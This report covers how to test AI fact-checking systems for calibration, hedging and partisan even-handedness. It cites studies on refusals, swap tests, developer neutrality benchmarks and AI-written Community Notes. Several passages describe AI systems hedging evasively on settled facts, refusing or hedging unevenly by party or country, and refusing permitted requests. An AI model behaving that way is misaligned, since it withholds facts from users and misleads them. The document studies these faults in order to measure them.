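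|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 86% |
| Decline the 20 unclear claims | 80 | 95% |
| Decline 20 claims at random | 80 | 86% |

Two systems that each decline 20 claims look equally cautious, even if users can learn about the evidence from only one system's refusals. An evaluator can tell them apart by making each system answer the claims it declined. If a system does as well on those claims as on the rest, its refusals carried no information about the evidence.

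Some evidence suggests that refusals can be informative. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that in 1,000 trials where GPT-4o could abstain, the model's confidence was a stronger predictor of abstention than the question's difficulty, with an effect about ten times as large.

The right confidence threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and an abstention earns 0, a system should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. A newsroom that publishes verdicts might want a higher threshold than a reporter who is looking for leads. An evaluator should state the penalty for mistakes in advance, since abstaining can't improve a system's expected score if wrong answers lose no points.

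Abstaining or hedging is evasive when the evidence is clear and only the subject is controversial. A system that answered the pay-raise claim with "experts disagree" would be withholding the fact that salaries did not rise. Such answers are especially harmful if the system gives them more often for one party's claims than for the other's. A useful hedge is specific to the claim and identifies the missing record or ambiguous word that makes the verdict uncertain.

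### How people read a hedged verdict

Even a justified expression of doubt can mislead. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw assessments by ChatGPT 3.5, a much older model, produced without web search. The model correctly labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and expressed uncertainty about the other two. Of the 20 true headlines, it labeled three as true and four as false, and expressed uncertainty about 13.

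Compared with participants who saw no AI assessments, those who had to read them were 9.12 percentage points more likely to believe the two false headlines that the model was unsure about, and 12.75 points less likely to believe the four true headlines that it wrongly rejected. Overall, the AI assessments did not significantly change how well people told true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans, which began by plainly stating whether the claim was true or false, widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

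The 9-point increase is weaker evidence than the size of the experiment suggests. It comes from an unplanned analysis of two headlines and about 490 participants, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 16.4 points. Also, 13 of the 15 headlines that the model was unsure about were true, so someone who knew its record would have been right to treat "unsure" as a sign that a headline was probably true. The participants did not know that record, but it shows that a system's expressions of doubt can carry an unintended message if they are much more common for one kind of claim.

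Park, Park and colleagues (2021), in *The presence of unexpected biases in online fact-checking*, found that labelling a rumour "Lack of Evidence" reduced belief in it about as much as labelling it "Mostly False". They showed 11,145 young American adults one of ten unproven rumours, with either a randomly chosen label or no label. Compared with no label, "Mixed Evidence" and "Divided Evidence" made no significant difference.

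The two studies differ in many ways, but wording may explain part of the contrast. ChatGPT's uncertain answers often began by saying that the event was possible, which makes a false headline seem more plausible, whereas "Lack of Evidence" emphasizes the missing evidence. Neither wording is neutral, so a developer cannot assume that readers will interpret "unsure" as a 50% chance that the claim is true.

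Hedging a well-supported answer can also push people away from it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave 304 people AI answers in hedged, neutral or emphatic wording. People moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of trials with hedged wording and 17.6% with neutral wording. These figures combine opinions with factual claims, and the AI's answers to the factual claims were always correct. Neutral wording also moved people's beliefs towards the AI's position more than emphatic wording did. When the evidence is strong, a plain statement seems to persuade people better than "I'm not sure" or "undoubtedly".

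People also respond to numerical confidence even when it is unreliable, so an unreliable number can do harm. Warren and colleagues gave 208 participants eight AI verdicts and made high certainty as common for wrong verdicts as for right ones. Participants still accepted 63% of the high-certainty verdicts, compared with 47% of the low-certainty ones.

They reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and accepted 73% of the correct verdicts but only 36% of the incorrect ones. The evidence was on the same screen, one click away. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where AI answers linked to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links. This is a good reason to put the decisive evidence in the answer itself.

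### A verdict in words

For the 2011 claim that Republicans "voted to end Medicare", a system could answer:

PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Washington Post called the claim that House Republicans voted to end Medicare false. It is settled that they voted for Paul Ryan's plan, which would have moved future Medicare beneficiaries into private insurance with government help towards the cost. The dispute is about whether that counts as ending Medicare. It does for those people if Medicare means insurance provided by the government itself, but if Medicare means government help with older people's health costs, the plan would have changed it but kept it. More evidence about the plan would not show which definition is right.

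This answer states the settled facts without hedging, and it gives no percentage because the dispute is about a definition. A reader who already has a definition of Medicare in mind can get a definite verdict from it.

When the doubt is about the facts, the answer should identify the missing evidence. On the day Snopes checked the DMX rumour, a system could have answered, "There is no reliable evidence that DMX was vaccinated shortly before his heart attack. That does not prove that he wasn't. His medical records could settle it." A probability could be useful here, provided the system's past probabilities for similar rumours had proved accurate.

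An evaluator can ask a panel of fact-checkers to mark each part of such an answer separately. For the Medicare answer, they would judge whether the description of the plan is accurate, whether people use both definitions, and whether the answer leaves out a third reason for the dispute. A system that invented a dispute about a settled fact would lose marks for it, even if its wording sounded careful.

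## Testing whether verdicts are politically even-handed

An AI system's confidence can match its accuracy overall without matching it for either party's claims. Suppose a system rates equal numbers of Republican and Democratic claims with 70% confidence, and is right about 90% of one party's claims and 50% of the other's. Its overall accuracy is 70%, the same as its confidence, but it is underconfident about the first party's claims and overconfident about the second's. An evaluator must therefore decide what should be equal between the parties, then compare them directly.

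People who call a fact-checker biased can mean at least four things:

| What should be equal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Shares | The system calls the same share of each party's claims false |
| Error rates | It wrongly flags the same share of each party's true claims, and misses the same share of each party's false ones |
| Meaning | A "false" verdict is correct equally often for both parties |
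| Treatment | Equivalent claims get the same verdict, whichever side they serve |

All four sound fair. But if one party makes more false claims than the other, no system that makes mistakes can satisfy them all.

### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose each party makes 1,000 claims. The base rate of false claims is 40% for party A and 20% for party B. An AI system catches 80% of the false claims from each party, and 80% of its "false" verdicts are correct for each party:

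| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims that it calls false | 320 of 400 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| "False" verdicts that are correct | 320 of 400 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| True claims that it calls false | 80 of 600 (13.3%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A "false" verdict means the same thing for both parties, but an honest member of party A is more than two and a half times as likely to suffer a wrongful one. The arithmetic forces this result:

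share of true claims flagged = b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p × c

Here b is the base rate of false claims, p is the share of "false" verdicts that are correct, and c is the share of false claims caught. If p and c are the same for both parties but b differs, the share of true claims flagged as false must also differ, unless the system makes no mistakes.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give probabilities. They were responding to a dispute about software that American courts used to predict which defendants would reoffend. Its developer argued, correctly, that a high score meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. Critics were also right that the software wrongly labelled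 more of the Black defendants as dangerous.

Equalising the error rates would make "false" verdicts more reliable for one party than the other. If the system wrongly flagged 5% of party A's true claims as well, 30 of its 350 "false" verdicts on that party would be wrong. A "false" verdict would then be correct 91% of the time for party A and 80% of the time for party B, so readers would have good reason to trust it less when it concerned party B.

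Requiring a system to call an equal share of each party's claims false is the hardest standard to defend. If 400 of party A's claims and 200 of party B's are false, even a system that could judge every claim correctly would have to let 100 of party A's false claims pass and call 100 of party B's true claims false to reach 300 for each.

Equal treatment has a drawback too. Suppose the system finds a piece of evidence that is three times as common for false claims as for true ones. That raises the chance that a claim is false to 67% if it came from party A, and to 43% if it came from party B. A system that used the party label would therefore call party A's claim false and party B's true on the same evidence. Ignoring the label would give both claims a 56% chance of being false, which is too low for party A's claims and too high for party B's.

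Ignoring the party label is still the better rule for a fact-checker, because a verdict is about a particular claim, and a politician who tells the truth should not be judged by her colleagues' record. Ignoring the label also reduces accuracy less as the system finds stronger evidence. Error rates by party are worth publishing as a warning sign, but an evaluator who finds a gap has to look at the claims before calling it bias.

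### Unequal outcomes from fair judges

The example assumes the base rates are known, but in practice they are disputed. Measuring them requires verdicts, which the critics say are biased. Published fact-checks can't resolve the dispute either, because fact-checkers may select claims differently by party.

A biased answer key can make a fair system look biased. Suppose 200 of party A's 1,000 claims are false, and the fact-checkers who supply the key also label 80 of the party's true claims false. A system that got every claim right would appear to miss 80 of the party's 280 "false" claims, or 29%. If the key had no such errors for party B, an evaluator would conclude that the system was too lenient toward party A.

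One way around this is to have people from both parties do the judging. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues took this approach in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (*Nature*, 2024), a study of 9,000 politically active Twitter users from October 2020. Half had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and half a pro-Biden one. By the following summer, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group, which looks like strong evidence of bias.

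But the Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This held when professional fact-checkers rated the sites, when politically balanced groups of ordinary people did, and when only Republicans did. The researchers found the same association in seven other datasets, covering 16 countries between 2016 and 2023. A platform that suspended people for sharing such links, without considering their politics, would therefore have suspended more conservatives.

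This is good evidence against treating unequal outcomes as proof of bias, but it doesn't show that Twitter was unbiased, because the researchers did not establish why Twitter suspended anyone. They also used ratings of websites rather than individual stories, and a poor website can publish a true story. Ordinary people tend to distrust outlets they haven't heard of, so if conservatives share more obscure sites, Republican raters could have marked those sites down without judging their accuracy. People who post campaign hashtags are also not typical voters or politicians, so the findings may not apply to either group.

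Community Notes on X provides a second comparison. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a partisan imbalance in the displayed notes is hard to attribute to a few liberal editors. In a 2025 paper in *PNAS*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that these notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats.

But volunteers still choose which posts to write about. Allen, Martel and Rand found in a 2022 study of the programme, then called Birdwatch, that participants were more likely to criticise posts from the other party. Agreement between opposing raters can remove bad notes but can't add notes that nobody wrote. If Democrats looked harder for Republican errors than Republicans did for Democratic ones, the displayed notes would be lopsided even if each was correct.

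Grok and Perplexity also rate posts by Republicans as inaccurate more often, which could reflect either bias or a real difference in accuracy. To tell the two apart, an evaluator must run a test that controls what differs between the parties.

### Swapping the speaker

The most direct test keeps the claim fixed and changes the person making it:

1. Choose claims with settled answers that don't depend on who is speaking. "I voted against the bill" won't do, because changing the speaker changes the claim.
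2. Ask the system about each claim with a Democratic speaker, a Republican speaker and no named speaker.
3. Change an irrelevant detail, such as the speaker's star sign, to see how much the answers move for no good reason.
4. Change a detail that the system ought to notice, such as a record of false posts, to confirm that it is reading about the speaker at all.
5. Compare the answers claim by claim and average the differences.

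AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, ran a similar test in October 2026, varying the speaker's job instead of party. They gave 800 claims that PolitiFact had checked to seven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The same invented person was, for example, a line cook in one version and an accountant in another. None of the models rated claims as more likely to be false when the speaker had a lower-status job. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated those claims as slightly less likely to be false, by 0.62 points on a 100-point scale.

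The extra controls showed that all seven models used the speaker's profile, since they judged a speaker with two earlier false posts more skeptically. But when they could answer only "true" or "false", three models' verdicts barely changed with the speaker's record. A test that collects only one-word verdicts could therefore miss a real bias, so evaluators should also ask for a rating or a probability.

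Training changed how some open models responded to people's jobs. For example, OLMo-2 32B was slightly lenient towards people in lower-status jobs before its developers trained it to hold conversations and slightly harsh towards them afterwards, a change of less than one percentage point. Effects this small need to be compared with the effect of an irrelevant detail, because in an earlier stage of the project, training had shifted a model's response to a favourite-colour emoji by almost as much as its response to jobs.

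AlDahoul and Zaki tested party labels only on open models and with 552 politically neutral claims. Training made Llama-3.1 70B and Tülu-3 70B more suspicious of a "Proud Republican" relative to a "Proud Democrat", and shifted OLMo-2 32B in the opposite direction. The largest shift was equivalent to at most about 2.5 percentage points. In three model families, posts from a "Proud Democrat" also fared better than posts with no party label. The researchers suggest the models may have been reacting to the disclosure of a political identity rather than to the party.

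The test showed no sign of a consistent partisan bias, but it was narrow. It did not include the commercial models that people actually use. Restricting it to neutral claims avoided one complication but left out the claims on which partisan bias is most likely.

Swapping a statement's supposed author can complicate the test by making the statement surprising. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses a study by Germani and Spitale, who asked four AI systems how far they agreed with policy statements and varied the supposed author. One model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% with no author to 0% when the author was "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese individual would be expected to side with the Chinese government. The drop seems to reflect the mismatch between the author and the opinion as well as the author's nationality.

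The same could happen with parties. If a system rates a Republican's praise of a Democratic president's jobs record as doubtful, it may be biased against Republicans, or it may be treating the unexpected quotation as a possible fabrication. An evaluator can separate these explanations by including claims that help each party and attributing each claim to members of both. A system biased against Republicans will rate all their claims lower, while one that reacts to unexpected quotations will give lower ratings to members of either party who speak against their own side.

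### Mirrored claims

Swapping speakers can't detect a system whose bias depends only on what is said. An evaluator needs pairs of claims that help opposite sides and are equally true to detect that bias. The evaluator writes a claim about one party, replaces that party with the other, has a panel confirm that the same verdict fits both claims, and then compares the system's answers.

The third step is the difficult one. The parties have done different things, so real political claims seldom have a perfect mirror image. For example, the claims "Democrats in Congress gave themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022" and "Republicans in Congress gave themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022" are both false, because neither party's members got a raise. But Democrats controlled both chambers at the time, and the House did raise its office budgets by 21%. A fact-checker who gives partial credit for the budgets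 could fairly give slightly more to the claim about Democrats.

Invented events avoid this problem. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) uses legal scenarios set in the future in which one country commits an act such as a war crime against another. Each scenario has a second version in which only the two countries' names are swapped. Seven open models classified each act, rated its severity and argued each country's case. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored how unevenly each model had treated the two versions, on a scale from 0 to 15.

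Two long answers always differ somewhat, so Abboud and colleagues included pairs of fictional countries and pairs of real countries with no recent conflict as controls. Without them, an evaluator might have mistaken ordinary inconsistency for bias. Every model treated pairs of countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls, by 0.50 to 2.11 points. The researchers also recorded when a model refused to answer, or rejected the scenario as wrong, for only one of the two countries. These one-sided responses explained much of the difference for some models.

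Both ideas would also work for political parties. An evaluator could describe an imaginary bill or scandal set in a future year, swap Democrats and Republicans, and use two invented parties as the control. A system can't fact-check an imaginary event, so the test would show whether it describes and excuses the same conduct differently depending on the party, but not whether it searches harder for evidence against one side.

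A test should also mirror wording. In *PolBiX*, Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues rewrote German claims with milder or harsher words that changed the political connotation but not the facts, then asked six models whether each version was true. Judgemental words affected the verdicts more than political leaning did. If one party's supporters use more heated language, a system with this weakness will penalise them for their tone, and swapping party labels will not reveal it.

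### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes the best-known test by a developer. The evaluator asks a model for the same kind of help from two opposing positions, for instance an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and another in favour of Republican policy. A second AI model reads both replies and judges whether they are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the model refused. The company used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics:

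| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledges opposing views | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% | Under 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

These models are now old. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

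The middle column measures hedging. A high score is not always good, because an overall percentage can't show whether a model is balanced and adds "however" to both essays or adds it only to the conservative one. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, used the same prompts but measured how unequal the hedging was within each pair, which is more useful.

Their results also show why refusals need a separate column. Fine-tuning a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on slanted articles lowered its even-handedness from 82% to about 50%. When they labelled each article with its slant during training and then asked for unbiased answers, the score was 65%. The original model was the most even-handed of the three, but it also refused most often, 8.7% of the time against 0.5% for the model trained with labels.

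The scores also depend on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did the main grading, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. The AI graders' greater consistency doesn't necessarily make them more correct. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one reply said only that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude failed such pairs. This disagreement affected Llama 4's score the most.

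The test's main weakness for fact-checking is that it rewards similar answers, even though opposing claims may not be equally true. If one user asks for evidence that members of Congress raised their salaries in 2022 and another asks for evidence that they did not, a good system should give the second user a much stronger answer, because it would have to make something up for the two replies to be equally persuasive.

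A system that answered "Half True" to everything would be useless, but it would pass both the swapped-speaker and mirrored-claim tests. To guard against this, an evaluator can have a panel sort the pairs before scoring them. When both claims are false or both are true, the system's verdicts should match each other and the panel's. When one is true and the other false, matching verdicts are a mistake, and the evaluator can check whether the system makes that mistake more often in favour of one party.

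### The language of the question and the politics of the encyclopedia

A system may be even-handed in English and less so in other languages. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, asked 11 models to write supporting, opposing and neutral passages on 14 topics in 16 languages, about 74,000 passages in all. For each combination of model, language and topic, they measured where the neutral passages fell between that model's arguments for and against.

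The language of the prompt explained 62% of the systematic variation in that neutral point, and the choice of model only 12%. The models also shifted in similar ways, so switching to another company's model would not remove the effect. No language consistently moved the neutral point to one side, and a language that moved it one way on democracy could move it the other way on a different topic.

However, the systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was between passages on the same topic in the same language, and came mostly from how the researchers worded the request. They translated each phrase only once, so their translations may have caused part of the language effect. They also measured slant in essays, so we don't yet know whether verdicts on factual claims shift as much. These results are a reason to test a system in every language it serves, with several wordings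 of each question.

Amayuelas and colleagues also applied a grading method like Anthropic's to their passages. They found 14.5% of the pairs uneven, mostly on gender, immigration and climate change, and the unevenness was in the same direction for all 11 models. When they gave the same pairs to three AI judges, the share rated even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% depending on the judge. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini in Anthropic's table, so scores from tests with different judges are not comparable.

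Questionnaires are a poor substitute for these tests. Many researchers have given models the Political Compass, a set of 62 opinion statements, and found that most lean left and libertarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the lean in most of the eight models it tested, but showed that the result depends heavily on the instructions, the language and the answer format. In the study's design, a model that picked answers at random would land in the exact centre, so a centrist score may mean only that the model did not engage with the questions.

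An AI system's verdicts also depend on its sources, which can now include Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model. xAI presents it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' biographies of American politicians, using a program that estimates, sentence by sentence, whether the writer supports conservatives or liberals.

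In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. The Democratic ones split almost evenly, and their average lean was the same on both sites. The politicians' voting records suggest an explanation other than favouritism towards Republicans. Among 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, more conservative politicians had more conservative-sounding biographies on both sites, and the relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia.

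The researchers estimate that Grokipedia shifted each biography to the right by 0.067 plus 0.227 times the subject's voting score, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal records to +1 for the most conservative. For a Democrat at −0.3, the two terms cancel out. Biographies of more liberal Democrats moved left and those of more moderate Democrats moved right, but the party's average stayed the same, so an evaluator who compared only party averages would have missed both shifts.

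The program can't tell whether a sentence endorses a politician's views or only describes them. A biography that spends more time on a senator's positions may seem more partisan without being less fair. Wikipedia is also only a point of comparison, not a neutral standard. But these limitations don't easily explain one of the researchers' examples. Wikipedia simply reports that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion law, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate". An AI system that drew on both encyclopedias would find the same event in each, presented in ways that give different impressions of DeWine.

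### How developers and the US government define neutrality

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of an issue that has several legitimate sides, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each topic, ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 scored the replies from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

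The worst of OpenAI's older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions led to the most bias in the models' answers, and liberal ones led to more than conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That share is small partly because most replies have nothing to do with politics. If one reply in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones.

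Anthropic and OpenAI define even-handedness differently. Anthropic compares a pair of replies and asks whether each side got equal help, while OpenAI examines each reply for signs of slant. A model that wrote equally fiery essays for both parties could do well on Anthropic's test, but it would do worse on OpenAI's than a model that gave everyone a bland summary.

Both companies exempt settled facts from the requirement of balance. OpenAI expects balance where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic expects it where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The exemption is sensible, but someone has to decide which claims are settled, and fact-checkers and their critics often disagree about exactly that. Neither company's test measures whether factual verdicts are correct. OpenAI's test also leaves out web search, which current systems rely on when they check a claim.

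The US government has its own definition, which applies to language models that federal agencies buy. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and update their purchasing policies by March 2026.

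The truth-seeking principle fits fact-checking well. Under it, a system could call more of one party's claims false if more of them were false, and it should express specific doubts, as a good verdict does. The neutrality principle is harder to apply. The order sets no test or score for neutrality, and its ban on building in partisan judgements covers only intentional ones, but training can unintentionally produce a bias like OLMo-2's bias related to people's jobs. The only ideology the principle names comes from one side of American politics, so the definition of neutrality would itself fail a swap test unless it named one from each side or none.

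| | Neutral means | How to check | Are factual verdicts tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Equal help for opposing views | Paired prompts, with an AI grader | No |
| OpenAI | No opinions, slant or needless refusals | Five faults, with an AI grader | No |
| US government | Truthful answers and no favoured ideology | Left to agencies and their contracts | Required in principle, with no set test |

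A further definition is that people from both parties approve of the answer, which evaluators can measure without any answer key.

### Corrections from a partisan chatbot

He, Horne and Nevo (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information…* that people mostly do not discount verdicts from an AI system that leans against their politics, which makes bias in such systems matter more. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-5.1. One could search only left-leaning outlets such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC, and the other only right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. Each chatbot was told to reflect its side's principles and to cite one or two fact-checkers where possible.

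The 705 American participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a chatbot about each one and then rated it again. In the first study they used both chatbots in turn, and in the second they picked one. The average changes in trust were:

| | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines, study 1 | +0.93 | −0.96 |
| True headlines, study 2 | +1.09 | −1.02 |
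| False headlines, study 1 | −0.78 | +0.45 |
| False headlines, study 2 | −0.85 | +0.27 |

Most participants noticed which way each chatbot leaned, but this made little difference except for true headlines that were far from a participant's own politics. When a chatbot confirmed one of these, people's trust rose less if they saw the chatbot as politically distant than if they saw it as fairly close to the middle. For false headlines, the chatbot's politics had no detectable effect.

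A wrong verdict from the chatbot on a true headline lowered participants' trust in the headline by about as much as a correct one raised it. When participants could choose a chatbot, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Users of a biased system are therefore unlikely to correct for its errors, and many would choose a system that shares their politics.

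The experiment also bears on the finding by DeVerna and colleagues that the sources AI systems cite lean left. The left-leaning chatbot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of the true headlines, and the right-leaning one 80% to 86%. Restricting the sources by political side affected accuracy somewhat, but each chatbot was right about most headlines. The gap might have been larger if the chatbots had not both been able to cite the fact-checkers' articles.

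*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed a mistaken belief of theirs with ChatGPT. Some first read a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The conversation corrected their belief 28% less than it did for people who had read a neutral message, although the researchers had told the model to stay truthful in both cases.

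The two results are compatible. He, Horne and Nevo named some of each chatbot's news outlets and colour-coded its sources by political side, but only the other experiment told people that the chatbot itself was biased. Both involved short, one-off conversations, so neither shows what happens after people hear for months that a particular chatbot is partisan. But the second result means that a politician can weaken a chatbot's accurate corrections by calling it biased, even if it has passed every test of even-handedness.

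## Evidence that does not depend on fact-checkers' labels

If every fact-checker on a panel makes the same mistake, a test that uses the panel's verdicts as its answer key will count the mistake as correct. Evaluators can look for such errors by checking whether people of opposing politics approve of an AI system's answers, whether the answers are consistent with one another, and whether later records confirm them. Only later records can show that a verdict was right, and many political claims will never have any.

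### How Community Notes measures approval

Much of the data on approval across party lines comes from Community Notes, where volunteers on X rate one another's corrections as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). In the pilot version, X displayed the notes with the most helpful ratings, whoever the raters were, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025). One side could therefore get a note displayed by outnumbering the other. X now uses an algorithm that models each rating like this:

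predicted rating = μ + rater's intercept + note's intercept + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and a rater's intercept is how generously that person usually rates. The last term covers approval that depends on outlook. The note's intercept is the support that remains after allowing for these, and X displays the note if its intercept is high enough.

The algorithm finds the viewpoint numbers that best fit past ratings, without using anyone's stated politics. Two people who regularly disagree therefore get viewpoints with opposite signs. In practice, raters with negative viewpoints are mostly left-leaning, and those with positive viewpoints are mostly right-leaning (Li and Bakker, 2026, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*).

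Suppose that left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1, that μ and each rater's intercept add up to 0.4, and that a note needs an intercept of 0.4 to be displayed:

| | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Helpful overall | Note's viewpoint | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 helpful | 0 of 10 helpful | 90% | −0.5 | 0.10 |
| Note B | 34 of 40 helpful | 51 of 60 helpful | 85% | 0 | 0.45 |

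Note A has more helpful ratings, but X would display only Note B.

The real algorithm also pulls every intercept towards zero, which affects notes with few ratings most. If this pull weighed as much as two ratings, Note B would score 0.44 after 100 ratings, but a note with the same support would score only 0.38 after ten. A good note that arrives late and attracts few raters can therefore fail.

### A field trial of AI-written notes

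Since September 2025, X has allowed approved AI systems to propose notes. It labels these notes as AI-generated, and volunteers rate them under the usual rules. Li and Bakker built one such system and ran it from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, then GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The system declined to write notes for 29% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone and for another 7% because the evidence was insufficient.

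It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people. Only 814 of the posts had both kinds of note. After allowing for differences between individual notes and raters, they estimated these average ratings:

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
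| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes received better ratings across the political spectrum. That is clearly true of left-leaning and neutral raters, but the difference among right-leaning raters was tiny. The gap between left and right was also wider for AI notes (0.111) than for human ones (0.028). A typical AI note wasn't necessarily more divisive, though, because some human notes may have pleased the left and others the right, leaving a small average gap.

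Although the AI notes had better ratings, X displayed 13% of them, compared with 18% of the human notes. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. On those posts, the median AI note had 22 ratings and the median human note had 51.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 versus 0.18), and the difference in how many would have been displayed was not statistically significant. People who rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post gave them the same rating 71% of the time.

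When raters gave reasons, they were more likely to praise the sources in AI notes than those in human notes, and less likely to call the AI notes argumentative or biased. But among unfavourable ratings, about the same share marked the note as incorrect (24.0% for AI notes and 22.6% for human ones). The trial is good evidence that an AI system can write notes that people with different politics find helpful. It is weaker evidence that the AI notes were more accurate, since a calm tone and a link to Reuters can improve a rating even if the correction is wrong.

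### Seven months of notes

A larger study appears to show a much bigger advantage for AI. In *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, analysed 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones. The gap was wider for political notes, at 15.8% for AI and 5.7% for humans.

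Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, but Purnell did not. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, and can skip any that look difficult. Human volunteers write about whatever they like, including a lot of cryptocurrency spam. The choice of posts therefore probably explains some of the difference.

Purnell's other headline figure is a "verdict success rate" of 88.8% for AI notes and 68.5% for human ones. This is the share rated helpful among notes with a final status of helpful or not helpful. It excludes notes that the algorithm blocked because their support came too heavily from one side. X keeps those notes in the category "needs more ratings."

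By his own figures, 7,040 of the 22,499 AI notes in that category had too few ratings. The algorithm had blocked the other 15,500 or so, roughly half of all the AI notes, as polarised. Counting these as failures lowers the AI success rate from 88.8% to 26%. The lower figure is the better measure of approval across political divides, because it includes the notes that failed to win that approval.

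AI writers also had trouble recognising when a correction was unnecessary. In half of the unfavourable ratings of AI notes, raters marked the note as not needed. One note accurately stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not the person's location. The rules encourage this mistake because AI writers can only propose notes on posts they classify as misleading. The data therefore can't show whether AI writers would recognise a true claim, and the many accurate posts that users question get no displayed note.

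### Corrections that one side rejects

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that the candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. Users wrote about fifty Community Notes to correct the claim. Renee DiResta reported in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) that none of the notes appeared because raters could not agree.

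DiResta then built her own AI note writer for the November midterms. It looks for election posts that users want checked, and several models find evidence, draft a note and check one another's work. She approves each note before it goes to the raters. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), she writes that even well-supported, neutrally worded corrections on intensely partisan subjects often fail to appear.

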